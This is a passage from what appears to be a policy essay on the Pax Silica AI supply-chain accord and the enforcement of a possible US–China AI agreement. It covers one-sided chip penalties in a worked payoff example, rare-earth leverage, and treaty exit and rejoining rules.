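On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and its partners signed an accord to protect the AI supply chain as part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025. Early reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted nine governments, leaving out Singapore. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists all ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

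The list leaves out the two hardest suppliers to replace, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan does take part in the wider initiative, which had grown to 24 countries plus Taiwan and the EU by mid-2026, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within a week, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. As late as 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) counted only nine US partners.

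The signatories agreed to set up five working groups, including one on technology security and one on supply chains, and to better protect AI technologies that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of a promised $250 million fund the United States had spent or set aside.

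The text does not name China, but Beijing took it as an attack, and its foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI. The declaration could help a later AI agreement because most of the governments needed for a Montreal-style trade ban now belong to one group. But the group's members have not promised to limit their own AI. The Montreal Protocol's members could refuse to trade with outsiders without hypocrisy because they had accepted the limits themselves.

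### A penalty that only one side holds

Suppose the United States can impose a loss of 2 on China for racing, by cutting off chips, and China can't do the same in return. In the version of the race where each country does best by racing while the other holds back, China now does better by holding back whatever the United States does. If the United States holds back, China gets 3 by holding back and 4 − 2 = 2 by racing. If the United States races, China gets 0 by holding back and 1 − 2 = −1 by racing. But once China is sure to hold back, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping the agreement.

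| Who faces the penalty of 2 | United States gets | China gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only China | 4 | 0 |
| Whichever state races | 3 | 3 |

China would do worse under a one-sided penalty than with no agreement, so it would refuse to sign and would build its own chips to escape the penalty, which is roughly what it has done since 2022.

The result changes if Washington also fears its own systems. In the version where racing harms the racer, the United States gets 2 by racing alone and 3 by holding back, so it keeps the agreement without any penalty. Leverage held by only one side can then support an agreement, provided Beijing believes that Washington sees the danger this way. Bessent's praise for the American lead gives Beijing little reason to believe that.

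China has leverage too, because it refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that cars, aircraft and weapons need. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on their export. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to suspend the controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each side suspended a penalty to avoid the other's, which is how a two-sided threat is meant to work.

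Both governments are now working to remove that balance. China is building a chip industry, and Pax Silica is meant to reduce its members' dependence on Chinese minerals. Each effort makes sense on its own, but if both succeed, neither government will have much leverage over the other.

Withholding chips has another flaw as a penalty. A threat deters only if the penalty stops when the other side complies, and the United States already withholds its best chips from China for military reasons. To use the embargo for enforcement, Washington would have to sell chips to a China that kept the agreement, which would shorten China's breakout time. It could reduce that risk by selling access to chips in inspected data centres abroad, or chips that stop working unless both governments renew a digital licence. Finke mentions proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so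 that each can halt training elsewhere by withholding its key. Either side could impose that penalty within minutes. However, no government has agreed to let a rival shut down its data centres, and the same chips may be running hospitals or air defences.

### Exit and penalties on the five tests

The damage from a withdrawal depends on which state leaves. An AI agreement would survive losing Ghana or even France, so a simple exit clause like Article 28 of the Paris Agreement would be enough for most members. Only the exit of a state that could train a frontier model needs a long notice period and continued inspections.

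A climate club's tariff is effective only if most of the world's big importers join. Controlling chip supply takes about five governments, and the United States and China could add their own demand that others stay within the limit. Together they could offer a third state a choice like the Montreal Protocol's, in which it could buy chips if it joined the agreement but very few if it didn't. Withholding chips would work far better for this than for holding the two rivals to their commitments to each other. But a single supplier that kept selling to outsiders could undo the restriction, and the chip industry in Taiwan or the Netherlands would want compensation for lost sales. Nvidia alone took a $4.5 billion charge when Washington blocked sales of one of its products to China in April 2025.

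Penalties for staying out are easy to apply fairly because treaty membership is public. It is much harder to tell whether anyone is evading the embargo, as chip smuggling shows.

A trade ban takes years to work, but a forbidden training run takes only days or weeks, so the ban must be certain enough to deter a government before the run starts. American policy has been very unpredictable. The US government stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

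The United States spent 107 days outside the Paris Agreement in 2020 and 2021 and then rejoined without conditions, and its absence had little effect on the climate. In 107 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. A state could leave an AI agreement, train the model it wanted, and then apply to rejoin with the lead it had gained. Members would have to make rejoining harder than it is under Paris, for instance by requiring the state to keep the new model only on inspected machines.
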